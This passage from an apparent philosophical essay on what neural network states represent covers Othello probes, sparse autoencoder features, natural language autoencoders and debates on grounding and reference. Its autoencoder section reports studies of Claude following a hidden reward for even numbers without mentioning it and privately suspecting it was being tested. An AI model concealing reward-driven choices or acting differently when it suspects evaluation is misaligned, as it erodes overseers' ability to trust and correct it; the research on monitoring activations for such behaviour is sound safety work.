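| White's | White | −1 | 1 | −1 |

If the network stores *m* and *t* along separate directions, a linear probe for colour has to compute some sum *αt* + *βm* + *k*. The sums for the two rows with black discs add up to 2*k*, and so do the sums for the two rows with white discs. So the sum can't be positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. A linear probe could still identify empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total. If it guessed the colour of the rest, it would be right about 76% of the time overall, close to the 75% in the table. The non-linear probe did better because it could multiply *t* by *m*, so the probe itself did part of the computation.

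For the layer as a whole, "black" and "mine" are two descriptions of one content, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. But they differ for the direction that the linear probe found. Over a game, the same movement along that direction goes with black discs on one player's turns and white discs on the other's, so reading it as "this disc is black" would be wrong about half the time, while "this disc is mine" would nearly always be right.

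Interventions support the content "mine" only if they separate ownership from colour. When Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour in the activations, the network's predictions changed to match. This shows that the network uses the state, but not whether the state represents colour or ownership, because a disc that changes colour mid-turn also changes owner.

Nanda and colleagues instead added one fixed vector, the "mine" direction for a given square. If that vector meant "black", it would have the right effect on Black's turns and the wrong one on White's. Measured against the altered board, the network's list of legal moves contained an average of 0.10 errors across 1,000 test positions, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. They also found parts of the network that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. The task gives a further reason to expect the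 network to represent "mine" rather than "black". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that working out which moves are legal requires knowing only which discs are yours and which are the opponent's.

The "mine" direction might instead track a disc's colour combined with whether the move number is odd or even. Nanda and colleagues labelled discs this way, treating black as "mine" on odd moves and white as "mine" on even ones. This normally matches whose turn it is, but an Othello player with no legal move must pass, and the opponent then moves twice in a row. After one pass, labels based on move number are the opposite of labels based on whose turn it is. Games with passes could therefore show which of the two the direction tracks.

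Another of their results illustrates Harding's worry about overlapping properties. The network also encodes which discs the last move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs made the network predict moves for a board where the disc had not flipped. Measured against that board, its predictions averaged 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the intervention. But a disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who has just moved. If the "flipped" direction overlaps with the direction for ownership, the intervention could work by changing the encoded owner, even if nothing downstream uses the information about flipping. Applying an ownership probe before and after the subtraction would help show whether this happens.

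From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes the right list of legal moves without the complete board, in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first get every square right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a shortcut may suffice once few squares are empty. But editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network probably uses the board alongside any shortcut.

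### A bridge and a habit of flattery

Researchers know all the facts that a state might represent in Othello, but they have no such list for a general language model. In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find millions of features in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The best-known feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and for photographs of the bridge, which suggests that it did not represent only the English name. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

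The information the feature carries and the way the model uses it both support the label "Golden Gate Bridge". But this label names only a concept, and a concept alone is not a claim. Chalmers observes that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A thought log would have to record the whole proposition and also the system's attitude to it. When Claude was asked about its physical form, the amplified bridge feature seems to have supplied a topic for the answer, while the question supplied the rest of the claim.

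The same project found a feature for sycophantic praise that was active on flattering text. Amplifying it made Claude gush over a user who claimed to have invented the saying "stop and smell the roses". Here it is unclear even whether the feature represents flattery. It might just make Claude flatter people, as alcohol makes people talkative without representing talkativeness. Chalmers reserves the word "representation" for internal items that stand for something, and a feature can mark a property of a system, such as being sycophantic, without being a concept that the system has.

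The feature's response to other people's flattery is some evidence that it is a concept of flattery. The evidence is weaker than it would be in a person, because a language model reads and writes by the same process, so a state that makes flattering words more likely also helps it predict the next line of somebody else's fawning letter. A better test would be to amplify the feature and ask Claude whether a plain reply is flattering. If the amplification made Claude call the reply flattering, that would suggest a concept, whereas a change only in the tone of Claude's answer would suggest that the feature controls how Claude speaks.

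### Labels that a machine writes

People can't label millions of features by hand, so researchers have language models write the descriptions, as Heap and colleagues did. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, do this for single neurons, which they argue are easier to describe than most researchers had assumed. They check each description by, among other things, using it to predict the neuron's behaviour and writing new inputs that fit the description. New inputs are especially useful because ordinary text may contain few cases that distinguish two descriptions.

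One of their neurons responds mainly to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. This is the disjunction problem again. The neuron may represent Colorado, in which case its responses to tornadoes are errors, or it may represent "Colorado or a tornado", in which case they are correct. It could also represent neither by itself, if later parts of the network always combine it with other neurons that tell the two apart. We have to look at how the later parts use the neuron to decide between these, because all three are compatible with the same list of what activates it.

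The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, interprets activations by their downstream effects. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. Researchers average Jacobians over many positions in many texts to get one linear map for each layer, which turns an activation vector into a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, this version was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But a list of words doesn't settle Chalmers's question, since "kill" and "humans" could both be on it.

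### Translating activations into sentences

Sentences can express whole propositions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One, the *verbalizer*, turns an activation vector *h* into a short text *z*. The other, the *reconstructor*, turns *z* back into a vector *ĥ*. Training lowers the average of

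‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

The finished systems recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that the text means what it appears to mean. If the verbalizer wrote "cherry" for every cat and the reconstructor read "cherry" as cat, the reconstruction error would be the same. Training could produce this version of Putnam's shuffle. In some early experiments, the texts turned into gibberish while reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on texts by another model, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage. They then penalise the verbalizer for drifting from its starting point.

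They also check for private codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, which rules out a code that depends on exact wording or order. It doesn't rule out a consistent shift of meaning. If the models used "cherry" to mean cats, they could use "cerise" the same way. Ruling that out requires comparing the texts with something outside the pair of models.

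One comparison uses cases where researchers know what the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation that is evident from the conversation. The texts did better on these tests as training went on, although some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test. The texts also mostly agreed with the features that sparse autoencoders found.

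Researchers can test whether a model uses what a text says its activations represent by editing the text. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text for its activations suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the text, changed related words too, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting vectors to Claude's activations. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house". As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the original state was a plan.

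A second experiment avoids that problem. Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for a random odd number. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the text so that even numbers brought a penalty, and added the resulting difference to the activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit hadn't told it to prefer them. This is good evidence that the state carried information about the reward and that Claude used it. But it doesn't show that the edited state meant "penalty". Without the formula, Claude always gave an odd number, so merely wiping out the information about the reward would have had the same effect. Asking for *any* number would separate the two, because a penalty would still favour odd numbers and a missing reward would favour neither. (The original behaviour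 was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.)

The texts contain many false statements, and the rate did not fall with training. Given a passage about Korean royal records, one text named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more reliable than those that appeared once. Some errors may arise because describing a state in English encourages precision. The verbalizer may describe a state that means only "some Korean historical record" by naming a particular one, which gives the sentence a more definite content than the state. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could infer things from an activation and report them as if the activation had represented them.

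Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested but didn't mention it. In one scenario, the text described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can observe directly what Claude believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect the belief. Signs of suspicion were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and tended to become rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

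The state may instead represent the idea of a test rather than the belief that one is under way. The method flagged two of the 50 ordinary coding conversations used as controls, and both were about designing evaluations. The user had brought up the idea of a test in each, but nobody was testing Claude. Two cases are too few to settle what the state represents, but applying the method to more conversations that discuss tests and are plainly not tests themselves would show how often it flags the topic when the belief is absent.

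Anthropic has used such translations to audit models before releasing them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the texts suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to account for every mechanism in a network and towards more immediate safety work. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. This makes methods that monitor activations directly more urgent. Translating activations into text could help, provided that researchers treat the translations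 as leads to test with other methods. A translation that gets the theme right but the details wrong can still show them where to look.

### Finding cases where rival contents come apart

To choose between two contents, we need a situation where one would be true and the other false. We can then see whether the state is present, and what the system does because of it. The direction that goes with plural subjects had three candidate contents, and ordinary sentences can separate them:

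| Sentence | Plural subject? | Plural verb form? | Several things mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The children wave | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The children waved | Yes | No | Yes |
| The man with the children waves | No | No | Yes |

"Waved" has the same form for singular and plural subjects. If the direction is active in the first two sentences and not in the third, "plural subject" fits best. The test can only compare interpretations that someone has thought to include. Testing a fourth, such as "the subject is a group of people", would require a sentence with a plural subject that isn't people, such as chairs.

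A separating case can also give a mixed result. Suppose the direction is occasionally active for "The man with the children waves", and the model writes "wave" instead. Either the state has the content "plural subject" and is wrong here, or it has some broader content and is right. The downstream effect favours the first reading, since the model treats the sentence as though its subject were plural and makes a grammatical mistake. But this is a mistake only if grammatical English is the standard, which is why Harding's tests need a task.

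Sometimes two properties occur only together in training, as the coin and the far right of the level did for the coin agent. Until someone tests them separately, the content of an internal state that responds to them is at least underdetermined. Such tests show how the state behaves in new cases, but training may not have prepared the network to handle those cases consistently. If the state responds about equally to either property, and later layers treat both alike, there may be no fact about which one it represents, unless the network's history settles it.

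Harding thinks it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of two properties the activations represent if the properties are correlated in the training data and no intervention can change the information about one without changing the information about the other. This follows if content depends only on information and use inside the system. A follower of Millikan could still ask which property explained the system's past success. Failure to find a suitable intervention may also reflect the limits of the probes, so indeterminacy is the better explanation only after many different attempts have failed.

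Other rival contents apply in exactly the same possible situations. No photograph or edited activation can distinguish the two readings of "gavagai", and in Othello, "this disc is mine" is true exactly when "part of a disc of mine is here" is true. Researchers can safely ignore such pairs when predicting what a network will do, because both contents imply the same predictions in every case. The difference does matter when two contents have merely matched in every case so far. A feature that has always tracked both "this statement is false" and "people would call this statement false" would pass every test on familiar facts, but a monitor built on it could fail on the first falsehood that people believed.

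## Whether text and shared structure can fix what a language model refers to

A monitor for falsehoods has to track the world, but a language model learns mostly from what people have written about it, so its internal states might represent only words and the order they tend to come in. Researchers disagree about this. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the natural language processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

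### An octopus on the line

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its replies may seem sensible, but it has never come across a coconut, and knowing how the signal "coconut" goes with other signals would not help it pick one out from a pile of objects.

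Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail in some conversations, such as one where an islander asks how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. But good answers don't settle whether the models' words refer to anything, because the objection was that the octopus's signals would refer to nothing even if every reply made sense to the islanders.

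### Twin Earth and the history of a word

Being unable to pick out coconuts doesn't by itself stop the octopus from referring to them. In Putnam's example, a speaker refers to water without being able to tell it from XYZ, the liquid that fills the lakes on Twin Earth. If an English speaker had travelled there in 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water, pointed at a lake and said "That's water", the statement would have been false, because "water" in English refers to the liquid that English speakers have been dealing with all along, which is H₂O. *Externalism* is the view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

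Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply externalism to language models. They imagine Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. The name refers to Peano because Luke got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name would refer to nobody, because their marks have no such history.

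A language model could read the same sentence and repeat the same mistake. Its training text also has a history, and Luke didn't need to know the name's history to refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. A sceptic may say that belonging requires intending to use words as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can't be very demanding, because small children refer to things without being able to think about reference, but they leave open whether models can have it. They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only by text on a screen. If Izzy learned to converse normally, most people would accept that Izzy's words referred to things outside the chamber.

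This is a good reply to the argument that form can't provide reference, but it leaves some cases unsettled. A model learns from many communities, and British and American writers use "robin" for different birds. If nothing in the context favours either bird, there may be no fact about which one the model's "robin" refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that mixed training data could make reference indeterminate, and add that people have the same problem on a smaller scale.

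We also learn little from the reply about a model's internal states. Suppose we draw printed slips from a hat and they happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The word "Peano" arguably still refers to Peano, because an English speaker printed it, but nothing in the hat represents him. A model's words could likewise inherit their reference from us while its activations represented only patterns of words.

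If externalism applies to internal states, we can't read their contents from the weights. If the writings of Earth and Twin Earth in 1750 matched word for word, training on each could produce identical networks, as with the two coin games. Yet one network would have learned from people writing about H₂O, and the other from people writing about XYZ.

### Grounding through training

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state represents something in the world if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, perhaps through many intermediate steps, and training must have selected it because it carries that information. The second condition comes from theories that tie content to function, such as Shea's, and it makes it possible for a state to misrepresent.

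Text can satisfy the first condition, because people write about what they see and do. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said, but their thoughts are still about uranium. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to fine-tuning, which rewards accurate answers. They argue more cautiously that learning to predict text is sometimes enough, as with networks that learn to track the board in a game like Othello.

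Giving a model pictures or a robot body would not be enough by itself. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a *sensorigraph*, an implant that records everything a person senses and does. A network that learned to predict the next few seconds of such recordings would connect words with sights, sounds and movements. But like a text model, it would still learn from records of other people's interactions with the world, so it would also need the right history of selection. In a later blog post with the same title, they find some recent robot models more promising, because training selects some of these models' states for helping the robot choose actions that succeed.

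Cojocariu (2026) objects in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that every account of grounding is just another description, and that language can't produce the relation it describes. This is true of any theory, but a theory can correctly describe a process, such as digestion, without producing it.

A more serious difficulty is that more than one content may meet the two conditions. Suppose a state helps a model answer questions about uranium accurately. The state probably carries information both about uranium and about what well-informed people write about it. Either kind of information could explain why training kept the state.

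### Meaning without reference

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) doubt that meaning depends on reference. We understand "justice" without an object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist. Even "postage stamp" doesn't seem to get its meaning from the stamps we have seen. A country could issue stamps made of glass, or too small to see, and we would still recognise them as stamps. Roughly, something is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because "stamp" was already connected to "pay".

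This is a version of conceptual-role semantics that treats reference as one optional part of a concept's role. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model can learn such roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text, much as we can build a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its input never includes zinc ions, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

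AlphaFold's success shows that a network can infer much about something missing from its data. It doesn't show that any state in AlphaFold represents zinc rather than whatever holds those parts together. Twin Earth raises the same problem for "water", which would have the same role in a model trained on either planet's writings. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some concepts, but they hold that someone whose concepts are related in the right way can determine what those concepts refer to. This depends on how far a pattern of relations can narrow down what the concepts refer to.

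### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related and not what they are like in themselves. In 1928, Max Newman objected that this would leave us knowing almost nothing unless we could say which relations we meant.

Suppose four states in a network form a chain in which each state is close to the next, as red, orange, yellow and green are. Now take four spoons from a drawer and number them. Let *R* be the relation that holds between spoons 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4, and between no others. The spoons now have the same structure as the colours. We can do this for any structure. If *A* is a set with a relation *S*, and *B* has at least as many members, choose a function *f* that pairs each member of *A* with a different member of *B*, and define

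*R* = {(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) : (*a*, *b*) is in *S*}.

The chosen members of *B* then stand in *R* exactly as the members of *A* stand in *S*. So if any relation counts, the claim that something in the world has this structure implies only that the world contains enough things. Putnam's permutation argument uses the same construction.

The obvious reply is that *R* is just a list of pairs, while similarity between colours is a relation we can see. *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* defends a reply of this kind, which allows only real relations that people can experience, an idea from Carnap. But this reply no longer relies on structure alone. Lutz (2017), in *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!*, adds that knowing how objects are related is far from trivial, even if we don't know which objects they are.

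A researcher who finds that a network's states are structured like the colours can give the same reply by specifying that the relation is how similar the colours look to people. But the researcher chose that relation, so if the network represents colours whether or not anyone studies it, something besides the structure must connect its states to that relation.

### Squares and scalene triangles

Once we have fixed the relation, some structures settle much more than others. Compare a square whose sides are 1 unit long with a triangle whose sides are 3, 4 and 5:

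| Corner | Distances to the other corners |
|---|---|
| Any corner of the square | 1, 1 and 1.41 |
| Triangle, corner P | 3 and 4 |
| Triangle, corner Q | 3 and 5 |
| Triangle, corner R | 4 and 5 |

If someone erases the labels on the square, we can't restore them from the distances, because every corner has the same distances to the other three. There are 24 ways to assign four labels to the corners, and eight of them put every pair of labels at the right distance. For the triangle, only one of the six ways does, because the triangle is *scalene* (its sides all differ in length) and so has no symmetry.

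Even so, we can't tell from the triangle what its corners stand for. They could be three towns, three ships, or three colours whose differences are in the ratio 3 to 4 to 5. We can work out which corner is which town without a key, but only if we already know that the triangle is a map of three particular towns. Its lack of symmetry doesn't block Putnam's argument either, because Putnam reinterprets "distance" along with the labels.

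Lässig provides the best experimental evidence that structure can identify the members of a set. He scrambled the ten output units of networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to identify which unit stood for which digit. He measured how similar the incoming weights were for each pair of units, and searched all 3,628,800 orderings for the one that best matched the average pattern from five networks whose units he had already identified. For networks trained with *dropout*, which randomly switches off some units during training, he identified every unit correctly. For ordinary networks, he got 38% right, against 10% by chance, although both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well. With only two units, he did no better than chance even in the dropout networks, because the similarity between two units is the same in either order.

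These results show that a network's internal relations can identify each unit's place in a pattern. But Lässig took the digit labels from the five reference networks. If he had labelled their units A to J, the same search would have returned letters.

A defender of structure can reply that larger structures fit fewer things. Many groups of three towns are 3, 4 and 5 kilometres apart, but a table of distances between 10,000 towns probably fits only one region on Earth. The structure inside a language model is richer still, and if only natural relations count, as Lewis's theory of reference suggests, it may fit only one part of the world well. This is the most convincing case for structure, but fitting something is not enough to represent it. If the cracks in a dry lake bed happened to match the layout of the 10,000 towns, they would not be a map of them, because the towns did not affect the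 cracks. A model's structure is different because real towns affected what people wrote and so affected the model, but that answer depends on causes as well as structure.

### Models that come to resemble one another

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, according to which models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even between models of images and models of text. On this hypothesis, they converge because they all approximate the same statistical model of reality.

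Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested this with 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. One of their measures compares each image's ten nearest neighbours, the other images that the vision model represents as most similar to it, with the ten nearest neighbours of the matching text in the language model. It counts how many image-text pairs appear on both lists. Another measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities at once.

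Gröger and colleagues found that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated sets of vectors, and this false score grows as the vectors have more dimensions relative to the number of examples. Some vectors in the test had eight times as many dimensions as there were pairs. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, so two 30-layer models have 900 chances to match by luck, compared with 100 for two 10-layer models.

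To correct for both problems, they shuffled the texts so that each image had the wrong one, and recalculated the best score many times. They took the threshold τ to be a score that shuffled data would exceed at most 5% of the time, and turned each real score *s* into

(*s* − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if *s* was below τ. For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes about 0.14.

Before the correction, CKA scores rose with the capability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. After it, the correlation was 0.45 and the scores no longer rose systematically. The neighbour measure kept a correlation of about 0.85. More capable models are therefore increasingly alike in which examples they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis* and regard it as a refinement of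 the Platonic one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the Platonic hypothesis posits a very strong kind of agreement, while the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, a much weaker kind.

Even weak agreement can identify a great deal. In the triangle, P and Q are each other's nearest neighbours, and R's nearest neighbour is P, which is enough to tell all three corners apart without knowing any distances. Real embeddings also share enough structure for translation. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Lample and colleagues (2017), who matched words across languages without any example translations. Each language's words form a cloud of points, and a program searches for a rotation that lines one cloud up with the other. This works only because the clouds are irregular, like the scalene triangle.

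But lining up two clouds matches words with words, not with things. If we lined up the English of 1750 with the English of Twin Earth, we would match "water" with "water", though one refers to H₂O and the other to XYZ. A few links to something outside the text can supply the missing connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who showed GPT-3 the numerical screen codes for some colour words. GPT-3 could then often give suitable codes for other colour words. The examples linked words to screen codes, and GPT-3 extended that link to new words largely by using the structure it had learned from text.

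Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that alignment between models does not fix content. Even perfect alignment would leave the disjunction problem unsolved, because it wouldn't determine whether a state that two models share means "dog" or "dog or horse". The evidence fits the modest claim that models trained on a lot of data develop similar useful structures. Landau and Keren think anyone who claims more must explain what those structures do in each model.

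They take the correction by Gröger and colleagues as a sign that this philosophical worry has practical consequences. But the two problems are separate, because shuffling the texts can show whether two models agree by chance but not what their shared states represent.

Convergence still needs an explanation, and the natural one is that images and texts are both products of the same world. Convergence therefore supports the view that models carry information about the world. It is weaker evidence about what they represent, partly because people took the photographs and wrote the texts, so some of the agreement may come from how people choose and group things.

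### Whether the model uses the match

Iwan Williams points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that even if a language model's states for colour words have roughly the same pattern of similarities as the colours themselves, the model might be relying on patterns in how people use those words. If the patterns of use mirror the colours, anything that mirrors those patterns will mirror the colours too.

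Williams therefore requires the model to *exploit* the correspondence, meaning that later processing must respond to the relations among the states, and the model must succeed because those relations match the thing they are said to represent. If the differences in hue between someone's neurons matched something in the environment, the match would be irrelevant, because nothing in the brain responds to their hue. Distances between a frog's brain states might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies.

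There is some evidence that models respond to such relations. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that models answer questions about capital cities partly by adding a vector to their activations. The vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" also tends to turn "China" into "Beijing", although it had no effect in 37% of cases.

It is harder to show that a model succeeds because its states match the world. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task were to name the capital, but right if it were to predict what people would write. According to Williams, a model that has only been pre-trained succeeds when its words are probable. Such a model could still use an accurate representation of geography to produce a probable answer, just as a novelist may need to know the facts to write a character who gets them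 wrong.

To find out whether a model's activations represent facts or word patterns, researchers need cases where the two differ. Texts about Australia may well mention Sydney more often than the capital, Canberra, and texts about Nigeria may mention Lagos more often than the capital, Abuja. Williams suggests adjusting a layer's activations to fit either the real capitals or the word patterns more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves the model's performance more.

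Chen and colleagues (2023) carried out part of such a test. They found directions in two language models that matched latitude and longitude, and shifted the activations for cities along them. The models became much worse at naming a city's country when the city was moved away from its true position, and only slightly better when it was moved closer. This is evidence that the models use something that corresponds to location. But Chen and colleagues scored the answers by whether they were true, although these models had learned only to predict text, and they did not try the rival adjustment based on word patterns. If both adjustments helped equally, the match with the world would give no reason to say that the states represent cities rather than the way people write about them.
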